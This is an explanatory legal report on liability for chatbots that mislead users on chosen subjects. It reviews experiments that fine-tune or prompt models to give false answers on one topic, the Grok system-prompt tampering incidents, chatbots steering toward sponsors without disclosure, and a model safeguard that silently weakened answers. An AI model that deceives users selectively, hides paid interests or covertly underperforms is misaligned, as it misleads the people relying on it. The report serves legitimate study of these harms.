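# Legal liability for chatbots that mislead users on selected subjects

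## How a chatbot comes to mislead on one subject, and who is involved

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Almost all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. The company that offers the chatbot usually adapts the model first, by training it further on the company's own examples or by writing instructions that precede every conversation. The same methods can make a chatbot wrong about one subject, such as the fees on a particular financial product, while it remains right about nearly everything else.

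Several bodies of law could determine who is liable for harm caused by such a chatbot. In the United States, they include the federal ban on deceptive business practices, the older law of misrepresentation and defamation, and product liability. In the European Union, they include the AI Act, consumer law and product law. No court in either jurisdiction has decided a case on exactly these facts, so much of the answer has to be inferred from other kinds of cases.

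### Selective deception and its neighbours

In selective deception, a chatbot misleads users on chosen subjects but answers accurately on others. The accurate answers help the deception succeed. People soon abandon a chatbot that is wrong about everything, but someone who has checked a dozen answers and found them right has little reason to check the next one.

A hallucination is a false answer that arises from a model's technical limits, not from a decision to mislead. A user cannot distinguish a hallucination from a deliberate falsehood by looking at the answer. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the system, from its training data or the conversation, and if a reader who believed and acted on it would advance the goals in the system's instructions. This test suits researchers examining a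 model. It fits the law less well, because the aim that matters in law is usually a company's or a person's, and because a system trained thoroughly enough on a false fee might retain no trace of the true one.

Open bias is a slant that users can see if they look. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok so that it would assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. This bias was fairly open because xAI had said two months earlier that it was publishing Grok's instructions, though it is unclear how many ordinary users read them.

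A refusal at least tells users to look elsewhere, but a chatbot can also weaken its answers without telling them. This practice led to a dispute in June 2026, after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard for requests about building highly capable AI. The safeguard would "limit effectiveness" on such requests without notifying the user, according to the system card (the developer's published safety document), which *Behold Mythos!* quotes. Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack matching safeguards, in a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, in a statement that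 Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. These accounts identify no false statement by the model, and the system card did disclose the policy. But a user who received a deliberately weakened answer would have taken it for the model's best, which brings the case closer to deception than an ordinary refusal.

### The Stuttgart experiment

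The clearest demonstration that selective deception is technically possible is *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Stuttgart. The researchers fine-tuned four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, which means that they trained each model further on a small set of examples to change how it behaves. The examples were trivia questions with answers, on geography, history, science, music and films. In each training set, the researchers falsified the answers on one subject and kept those on the other four correct. The false answers were plausible, such as another actor's name or a different date.

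The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models a hundred new questions per subject. They scored an answer as "deceptive" if it was wrong and the same model had answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. On average, about 97 of every hundred answers were deceptive by this definition.

| Model | Misleading answers on the falsified subject | Misleading answers on the other subjects |
|---|---|---|
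| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% |

The difference was statistically significant for every model and every subject. The weakest result came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which still gave true answers to more than half of the questions on the falsified subject, so a user who spot-checked it there could easily have been reassured.

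However, "deceptive" here means only that fine-tuning introduced a wrong answer. The scoring does not measure intent, and the intent to mislead came from the researchers. The 3 to 5% labeled deceptive on other subjects is presumably accidental damage from the same training.

The research is also limited because the subjects were neutral trivia and the researchers did not test whether people believed the answers. The training also made the models' answers clipped, which a real user might have found odd. In a separate test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced more toxic text after fine-tuning on false trivia answers, including stereotypes about religious and ethnic groups. Such side effects would be a problem for a business that wanted its chatbot to mislead users discreetly on one subject.

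All four models date from 2024, which is old for this field. No later work appears to have repeated the five-subject design on current models, but several experiments cover parts of it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight open models (models whose files anyone can download) on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models then favoured the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 0.31 percentage points lower on a broad test of knowledge than the same model after equivalent truthful training, a difference well within what chance could produce. Both versions scored about four points below the original model, and scores on some subjects fell much further, so "accurate on everything else" is only roughly true.

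Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. It repeated the falsehoods from its training and kept its general ability, but here too there was spillover. After training on mildly wrong answers to mathematics problems, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd answers. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), members of the Stuttgart group, report a similar shift in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models after training on false trivia, but they did not test whether the models stayed accurate on other subjects. These results suggest that training a chatbot to understate a fee, which is a mild falsehood, would cause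 little spillover and give users little to notice, though none of the experiments tested this.

Outside the laboratory, the closest parallel to training a chatbot to deceive selectively is political censorship. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares models on 145 political questions and finds that those developed in China refuse more often, give shorter answers and are inaccurate more often. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers flagged both refusals and inaccurate answers as potential censorship. An analysis of liability needs to separate the two. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models frequently gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong but occasionally gave correct ones, which indicates that the models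 contained the true information. They chose test questions that the models tended to answer inaccurately, so their results don't show how often the models give false answers about Chinese politics overall.

### Hidden instructions, altered data and paid placement

Writing an instruction takes almost no skill, unlike fine-tuning. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, which is text the operator places before each conversation and users normally never see. In a further experiment, Vaugrante and colleagues instructed several models to mislead. With the instruction in the system prompt, GPT-4o gave misleading answers 53% of the time, OpenAI's o1 about 71% and Meta's Llama 3.3 about 98%. When the same instruction came from the user, o1 refused every time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was being deceptive. The instruction covered every question rather than one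 chosen subject. Some models were also poor at maintaining the falsehood. Llama misled again in only about 8% of follow-up questions, compared with 73% for GPT-4o.

Two incidents at xAI in 2025 took this route in public. In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but a user who asked it about misinformation in that period could have received an answer without the most relevant evidence, while answers on other subjects were unaffected. This comes close to selective deception by omission.

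The change of 14 May 2025 was much cruder. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok answered a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics, then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that somebody had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In one reply, quoted by SpaceDaily, Grok attributed the behaviour to instructions from "my creators at xAI", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can make up claims about its own instructions. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and, as IT-Online reported, began to publish Grok's system prompts. The episode failed as deception because the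 turn from baseball to South Africa was obvious. An instruction confined to questions about South Africa would have been far harder to spot.

A chatbot can also pick up falsehoods from the text it was trained on or the sources it retrieves when it answers. Tian and Rizoiu recall that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading web pages. They also tested the effect of training data using a real rumour, a set of Facebook posts that greatly inflated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. After training on the posts, a model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The person who plants false data need not have any connection with the company whose chatbot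 repeats it.

Paid placement has the plainest commercial motive of the ways a chatbot comes to mislead. It is a form of steering, which means designing a system so that its answers serve an aim other than the one the user asked for or would expect. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 23 models to recommend flights and gently encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. The researchers detected no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, but the models misled by omission. When they brought up a sponsored flight that the user had not asked for, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-ran the experiments on an enlarged pool of models, found that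 a short counter-prompt from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, though this helps only users who already suspect a problem.

The Stuttgart experiment left open whether people notice, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives a partial answer. In the study, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. With ordinary search, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, but participants' score for identifying the promoted books fell too, to 9.5%. These figures apply to a misquoted fee only by analogy, because an e-book is a small purchase and promotion is not the same as a false statement of fact.

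Large platforms acknowledge a different kind of advertising. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the general pattern in such products as clearly labelled units separate from the answer. On this evidence, hidden placement inside the answer remains something researchers have produced in tests.

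### The four roles

Up to four parties can stand behind a misleading answer. The base-model provider is the company that trained and released the general model on which the chatbot runs. The fine-tuner is whoever carries out the fine-tuning, whether that is the business offering the chatbot, a contractor, or a stranger who publishes the result for others to use. The host stores a model or runs it for others; model repositories, cloud services and stores of user-made chatbots all count. The deployer is the business that offers the chatbot to the public under its own name. (The EU AI Act gives "deployer" a different meaning.)

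One company often holds several of these roles. In the Stuttgart experiment, OpenAI and Google were the base-model providers and hosts, and the researchers were the fine-tuner. There was no deployer, because the researchers never offered the models to the public. By contrast, xAI built Grok's model, controlled its instructions and offered the chatbot under its own name. As VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* notes, Musk owned both xAI and X, the social network inside which Grok ran. A small business might instead download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned and run it on a rented cloud service. Four separate parties are then involved, and each can blame the other three. The user sees only the deployer's web page and, as Vaugrante and colleagues observe, usually cannot trace what happened to the model before it was deployed.

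Some of the people who matter most may hold none of the four roles, such as a sponsor who pays for favourable answers or an outsider who plants false documents.

### The savings assistant and the medicines assistant

Two invented cases make it easier to compare how the rules apply.

In the first example, a financial company offers the public a savings assistant, a chatbot that answers questions about saving for retirement. Its answers on savings accounts, investment funds, tax and competitors' products are accurate, but it understates the fees on an annuity sold by the company's affiliate. An annuity is a contract in which the buyer pays a sum of money in return for later income. A user asks what the annuity costs, relies on the answer, buys the annuity and loses $40,000. Lawyers call this pure economic loss because the user suffers no bodily injury or property damage. Some legal claims are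 unavailable to people who have suffered only this kind of loss.

The medicines assistant answers questions about drugs accurately, including doses, side effects and most interactions, but it misstates the interactions of one drug. A user who already takes another medicine asks whether the two are safe together. The assistant says they are, the user takes both, and the combination causes a physical injury. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) estimates that 43 million US patients ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. It also warns that harm of this kind may go unreported, because hardly anyone is likely to search the patient's chat history after a catastrophe.

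Neither case specifies who did the fine-tuning or whether anyone at the deployer knew about the false answers, and several of the legal rules depend on those facts.

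## What counts as deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer-protection agency, and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is its broadest power. Section 5 bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce but does not define deception. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines it as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

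The statement is a letter to a congressional committee, and two commissioners dissented from it, but it has lasted. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), according to a legal outline from the ANA (2025), a trade association for US advertisers.

### A representation, omission or practice

An express claim states its point outright, so the FTC can establish its meaning from the words alone. If the savings assistant tells a user that the annuity costs 1% a year when it costs 3%, the FTC does not need a survey to show what the user understood.

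An implied claim can be harder to prove. In the 1970s the FTC challenged a Listerine label that read "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that together they implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. When the implication is less clear, the agency needs outside evidence such as surveys or expert opinion. In 1976 the commissioners dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because the agency's lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

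An omission counts as deception when it turns what the company said into a half-truth. Suppose the assistant correctly gives the annuity's sales charge but leaves out a larger yearly charge. A user who asked what the annuity costs will take the answer as complete.

Companies do not have to volunteer everything that might be useful. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, gives the example of car buyers, who need to know a car's full price but not how its engine works. By the same reasoning, the financial company does not have to explain how it trained its assistant, unless its silence leaves users with a false belief that matters to their decision.

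The FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception predates chatbots, but it covers oral statements, including what sales representatives tell customers. It seems a modest inference that it also covers what a company's own assistant tells customers on the company's website.

### Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer

The FTC considers how reasonable members of the audience would understand a claim, and it does not have to prove that the claim fooled anyone. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, but a bakery is not liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC has used since 1963. When a company targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. For the savings assistant, that group is people planning for retirement, many of whom have never bought an annuity.

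The company would probably argue that it warned users that AI can make mistakes, and that the annuity contract states the true fee. Neither argument looks strong. According to the 1983 statement, fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not correct a misleading claim, and a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. In *Peacock Buick* (1975), the FTC rejected a car dealer's defence that its contracts described credit insurance as optional, because sales staff had misled some customers into ignoring that wording.

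A general notice about mistakes also leads users to expect occasional random errors, when the savings assistant makes the same error every time, in the seller's favour. A prominent and specific disclosure might do better. In *Beneficial Corp. v. FTC* (1976), an appeals court rejected the agency's view that no added wording could stop the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" from being deceptive.

The FTC also generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. Puffery can be hard to identify. The agency refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertisements for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerated claims gave the phrase weight. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, classifies AI slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. He was responding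 to a July 2026 FTC proposal on undisclosed steering, which the next section covers. If he is right, the financial company risks little by calling its assistant "smart". "Independent" is harder to excuse, because it is a checkable claim about whose interests the assistant serves.

The FTC can also act against an opinion, such as "This annuity is good value," if the speaker does not honestly hold it or if listeners would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. When a chatbot gives the opinion, it is unclear whose honest belief would count. The second ground does not depend on the speaker's belief, and the agency generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact.

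### Material

Materiality should be the easiest step in both invented cases. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it has found information about cost or safety material. Mufarrige calls the total price of a product "plainly material to most consumers". He also cites *FTC v. Corpay* (2026), in which a federal appeals court found that a company had violated Section 5 by falsely telling customers they would pay no transaction fees. The case is recent authority that a false statement about fees is deceptive, though the statement in that case was not made by a chatbot.

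The medicines assistant may not be selling anything, but its answer could still be material if it leads a user to take two drugs together. The 1983 statement says that material information can affect conduct other than a purchase. Its example is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which mattered to people who already owned the car. Wrong instructions for taking a medicine seem at least as important.

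One passage in the statement favours AI companies. The FTC says it will look closely before bringing a case about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. Sayyed argues that many general-purpose AI services fit this description, while accepting that some answers are harder to evaluate. But an annuity is expensive, and most people rarely or never buy one. Selective deception also weakens the market discipline that the passage relies on, because users who test the assistant on subjects they know will find it accurate and come back.

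### Evidence and motive

A company that makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. If it has none, the claim is deceptive for that reason alone. The duty to have this basis, called substantiation, is useful against selective deception because the FTC does not need to find out how anyone altered the model. It can ask a company that advertises "accurate answers about fees" for its tests. If the company tested only general accuracy, it has little basis for a claim about the annuity, and if it tested answers about the annuity, the results will show the false fee.

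A company's motive does not affect whether its conduct is deceptive. Sayyed, who criticises much of the FTC's 2026 proposal, agrees with it on this point and calls it "well settled", citing *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005). The company could therefore be liable whether an executive ordered the false fee or a contractor introduced it through careless training data.

Evidence of intent still helps the FTC. If a company meant to imply a particular message, the agency presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable, and it infers that the message was material. The company's knowledge also affects whether consumers can get their money back.

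### The answer, the marketing or the silence

A case against the financial company could target the false answer about the fee, the advertising that calls the assistant accurate or independent, or the failure to mention that an affiliate sells the annuity. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that also commented on the 2026 proposal, stresses that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise. All three could qualify, but they raise different problems.

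The false answer fits the 1983 test best because it is an express claim about cost, made to someone deciding whether to buy. Enforcement would be difficult in practice because the company gave the answer in a private conversation, and the wording may vary from user to user. One wrong answer could be a hallucination, and a single complaint is unlikely to interest a national agency. The FTC would want many transcripts showing the same understated fee.

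Advertising is easier to prove because it is public and the same for everyone. However, a general accuracy claim might be literally true. If one question in fifty concerns the company's own annuity, and the assistant gets all of those wrong and everything else right, its overall accuracy is 98%. The FTC would have to argue that "98% accurate" implies that the errors do not all concern the company's own product. That seems a fair reading, but the claim is implied, so the agency might need a survey to support it.

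An assistant that doesn't mention the affiliate may mislead users, depending on what they already believe. If the annuity carries the company's name, most people will realise that the company profits from selling it. But if the assistant compares the annuity with competitors' products and presents the result as neutral, knowing about the affiliate could change how much weight users give the comparison.

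### Hidden advertising and endorsements

The law is clearest where a company hides a commercial interest. A policy statement from the FTC (2016) applies the 1983 test to advertising that looks like ordinary content. An advertisement is deceptive if its format leads reasonable consumers to think it is impartial or comes from someone other than the advertiser, even if its product claims are true. The format matters because people give less weight to a recommendation when they know the seller is behind it.

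FTC staff had already applied similar reasoning to search engines. In 2013 letters, they told search companies to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones and said that a voice service should disclose paid results aloud. A chatbot that recommends a product in conversation is similar. In the airline experiments by Wu and colleagues, models often recommended sponsored flights without disclosing the sponsorship. A business that did this to real customers would take a serious legal risk even if it quoted every fare correctly.

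The FTC's Endorsement Guides cover messages that consumers are likely to take as the views of someone other than the advertiser. They call for disclosure of any "material connection" between endorser and seller, such as payment or common ownership, that the audience would not expect. Since a 2023 revision, an endorser can be something that merely appears to be a person, group or institution. This could include a chatbot that presents itself as a neutral adviser, but probably not one that plainly speaks for the seller. The guides are not binding rules, so the FTC would still have to prove deception under Section 5.

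A binding rule on reviews and testimonials took effect in October 2024. One provision bars a business from misrepresenting that a website or entity it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category of products that includes its own. An "independent" savings assistant that rates annuities comes close to this description. It is untested whether a chatbot's answers are "reviews or opinions" or whether an affiliate's annuity counts as the company's own product. These questions matter because breaking a rule has heavier consequences than breaking Section 5 alone.

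### What the FTC's AI cases have attacked

The FTC has repeatedly brought cases over false claims about AI, often called "AI-washing". According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a case the FTC announced in May 2026 was its thirteenth since 2024. Seven of the latest eight cases involved claims made to other businesses, so the typical victim was a small firm buying an AI tool.

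The FTC's case against DoNotPay comes closest to one about chatbot answers. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which generated legal documents and advice. The complaint alleged that nobody at DoNotPay had tested their quality, according to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). It also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for violations of the law. The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

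In a concurring statement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, later the agency's chairman, wrote that customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective court filings, with potentially "ruinous consequences". But the FTC treated this harm as a result of the deception. Two advocacy groups asked the agency to strengthen the order, one by requiring warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate and the other by requiring independent audits. The agency refused both in letters published as *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.* (2025), which describe the core deception as "overstating the legal capabilities of its online service".

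Workado sold a detector that predicts whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model behind the detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on abstracts of research papers and published it for anyone to use. The 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. The students' best result on a mix of non-academic human and AI writing was 74.5%. The model correctly identified non-academic AI writing only 53.2% of the time, which the FTC compared to a coin toss.

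This pattern resembles selective deception because the model was reliable on one kind of text and poor on the kind that customers cared about, and one headline figure concealed the difference. The detector also gave users wrong verdicts directly, by highlighting sentences in red and labelling them "very robotic", but the complaint's only count concerns the advertised accuracy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to email its customers about the settlement. It does not require Workado to make a payment or improve the detector. A similar order would stop the financial company from advertising its savings assistant as accurate, but would not in itself make the company correct the fee.

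The Air AI case is less like the savings assistant. The company sold business coaching and "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The FTC (2025) alleged that it falsely promised buyers large earnings and refunds, and that some of them lost as much as $250,000. The charges did not concern what the AI told the people it called or chatted with. Air AI and its owners settled in March 2026 (MLex, *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices*, 2026) and accepted a ban on selling business opportunities.

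In the May 2026 case, the FTC accused Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms of inventing an AI capability. The firms sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used conversations picked up by smart devices to target advertisements. According to DLA Piper, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August, the FTC finalized orders totaling $930,000 (FTC, 2026).

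None of these cases rested on what a chatbot told a user. Neither did the other cases that DiResta (2026) surveys in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, nor the Growth Cave case, the subject of DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026). Growth Cave said its software would automate almost all the work of running an online course, but users had to do much of it by hand. DiResta describes the FTC as cutting back enforcement over what AI products do while continuing to pursue false statements about them. In December 2025, the FTC also withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service whose users could have generated fake reviews.

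In 2014 the FTC charged the dating company JDI Dating with using computer-generated profiles to send users messages that appeared to come from real people, so that users would pay for a membership in order to reply. JDI Dating settled, so no court ruled on the theory, and its software was far simpler than a chatbot. But the case suggests that Section 5 can cover deceptive automated messages themselves, and that the FTC has focused on marketing because of the cases it chose to bring, not because the law limits it to marketing.

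### Remedies and their limits

The user who lost $40,000 on the annuity cannot sue under Section 5. Only the FTC can enforce it, as a federal appeals court held in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers* (1973). The user can complain to the agency, but it may not act.

The FTC can readily obtain an order to stop the deception, and such orders often last 20 years. Refunds are harder to obtain. For decades the agency asked federal courts for refunds under Section 13(b) of the Act, which mentions only injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not authorise refunds. The ruling overturned an award of about $1.27 billion against a payday-loan business.

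The FTC still has two main ways to get refunds for customers. If the company has broken only Section 5, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding, as DLA Piper explains. It must then bring a second case in federal court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A financial company could therefore have to repay customers if it deliberately trained its assistant to understate a fee, but might not if it was only careless. If the company has also broken an FTC rule or certain other statutes, the agency can go straight to court for refunds.

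| Company | Basis of the FTC's case | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Section 5 | $193,000 |
| Workado | Section 5 | None |
| Cox Media Group and two others | Section 5 | $930,000 |
| Air AI | Section 5 and rules on telemarketing and business opportunities | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Cleo AI | Section 5 and a statute on online subscriptions | $17 million |

All five cases ended in settlements, and a settlement can include money that the FTC would have struggled to win in court. Air AI's payment was small because the company and its owners could not afford the full amount, according to the FTC. The agency alleged that Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, had misled customers about how much they could borrow and how soon. Its customers are receiving more than $15.8 million (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026).

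The savings assistant might also fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law that prohibits using false statements to obtain a customer's bank or card details. The FTC can enforce it as if it were a rule. Mufarrige notes that the agency used this law against Greystar, a large landlord accused of leaving mandatory fees out of its advertised rents. A user who entered bank details to buy the annuity after seeing a false fee would be in a similar position to Greystar's applicants.

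The FTC cannot seek civil penalties, which go to the government, for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek them from a company that violates an existing order, knowingly breaks a rule, or engages in a practice it knew the agency had already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends companies formal notices, including one about deceptive endorsements that it sent to more than 700 companies in 2021. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 per violation.

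The agency's authority also depends on who runs the savings assistant. The FTC cannot use Section 5 against banks, and federal law leaves much of the insurance business, including many annuities, to the states. If a bank or an insurer runs the assistant, banking regulators or state insurance officials would probably have to bring the case.

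## The FTC's 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering of AI answers

On July 1, 2026, the FTC released a draft policy statement that comes closer to describing selective deception than any other official US text. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 to companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) observes that the agency's earlier AI work had largely concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. The draft is not law. It grew out of a political dispute over state regulation of AI, which explains many of its examples and much of the opposition to it.

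### Origin in an executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to promote a single national AI policy in place of differing state laws. The order told the FTC to explain how federal law affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". It set a 90-day deadline, but the FTC took more than six months (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

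A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", had already set conditions for the models that federal agencies buy. It lists ideas that the administration objects to, including critical race theory and systemic racism. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue in a joint comment that the FTC's draft extends the same campaign to the private market.

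The FTC's commissioners voted 2-0 to publish the draft and took comments until July 31. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls the request for comments a "curious step", because a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency can give.

### How the argument works

The argument starts with AI companies' advertising. In a passage that Sayyed quotes, the FTC says these companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that they are trying to deliver the "best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. As evidence, the agency cites marketing copy from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers".

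The FTC argues that people rely on this promise. It cites a press report that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time.

The FTC says that a company is likely to deceive users if, without adequate disclosure, it steers its chatbot's answers toward "unexpected objectives" instead of what users asked for or would reasonably expect. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* reproduces this central sentence of the proposal. One of the FTC's examples, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

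The FTC considers the promise material because people use it to choose between systems. They might pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026).

The FTC accepts that a chatbot can serve several aims at once. In a passage that Zweifel-Keegan quotes in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, the agency says that users may expect a system to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, and that someone who wants entertainment may ask for a deliberately untrue answer. The agency objects only to aims that users would not expect and that the company has not disclosed.

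### Design decisions, hallucinations and refusals

Footnote 46 of the draft distinguishes steering from hallucination. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices and does not treat an inaccurate answer alone as a violation. A company can still face legal trouble over hallucinations if it claims its system makes fewer mistakes than it does, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

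Even Sayyed, who criticises much of the draft, calls this distinction sensible and wants the FTC to keep it. But some errors fit neither category. Suppose a contractor carelessly trains the savings assistant on an out-of-date price list, so that it understates the annuity's fee. Nobody chose to mislead users, but the model's technical limits didn't cause the error either. The draft would not clearly cover this case, but ordinary deception law would, because a false price can be deceptive whatever the company intended. If the company discovered the error and left it in place because sales were good, its inaction would start to look like a design decision.

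Footnote 40 deals with refusals. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, quotes the FTC as saying that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to produce content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". The footnote also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be good policy but says the FTC has not derived them from deception law. A user who runs into an undisclosed safety rule does not get what she asked for, just like a user whose answer has a hidden political slant.

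The best defence of the footnote is probably that people expect some refusals and can see when one occurs. This defence doesn't cover a chatbot that silently gives a weaker answer. The safeguard Anthropic first announced for Claude Fable 5 would have silently weakened answers to requests about building highly capable AI, which are not obviously requests for illegal content or help with a cyberattack. Under the FTC's theory, much would have depended on whether users could be expected to know about a policy Anthropic had disclosed in a technical document.

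### What disclosure would be enough

The draft lets a company pursue an unusual aim if it tells users. According to passages that the ACLU quotes, the disclosure cannot be "hidden away", and its wording must change what users expect. The further the aim departs from normal expectations, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. Arnold & Porter notes that the expectations of people other than the customer, such as employees, may also matter. If an employer buys a chatbot for its staff, telling only the purchasing department about the aim might not be enough.

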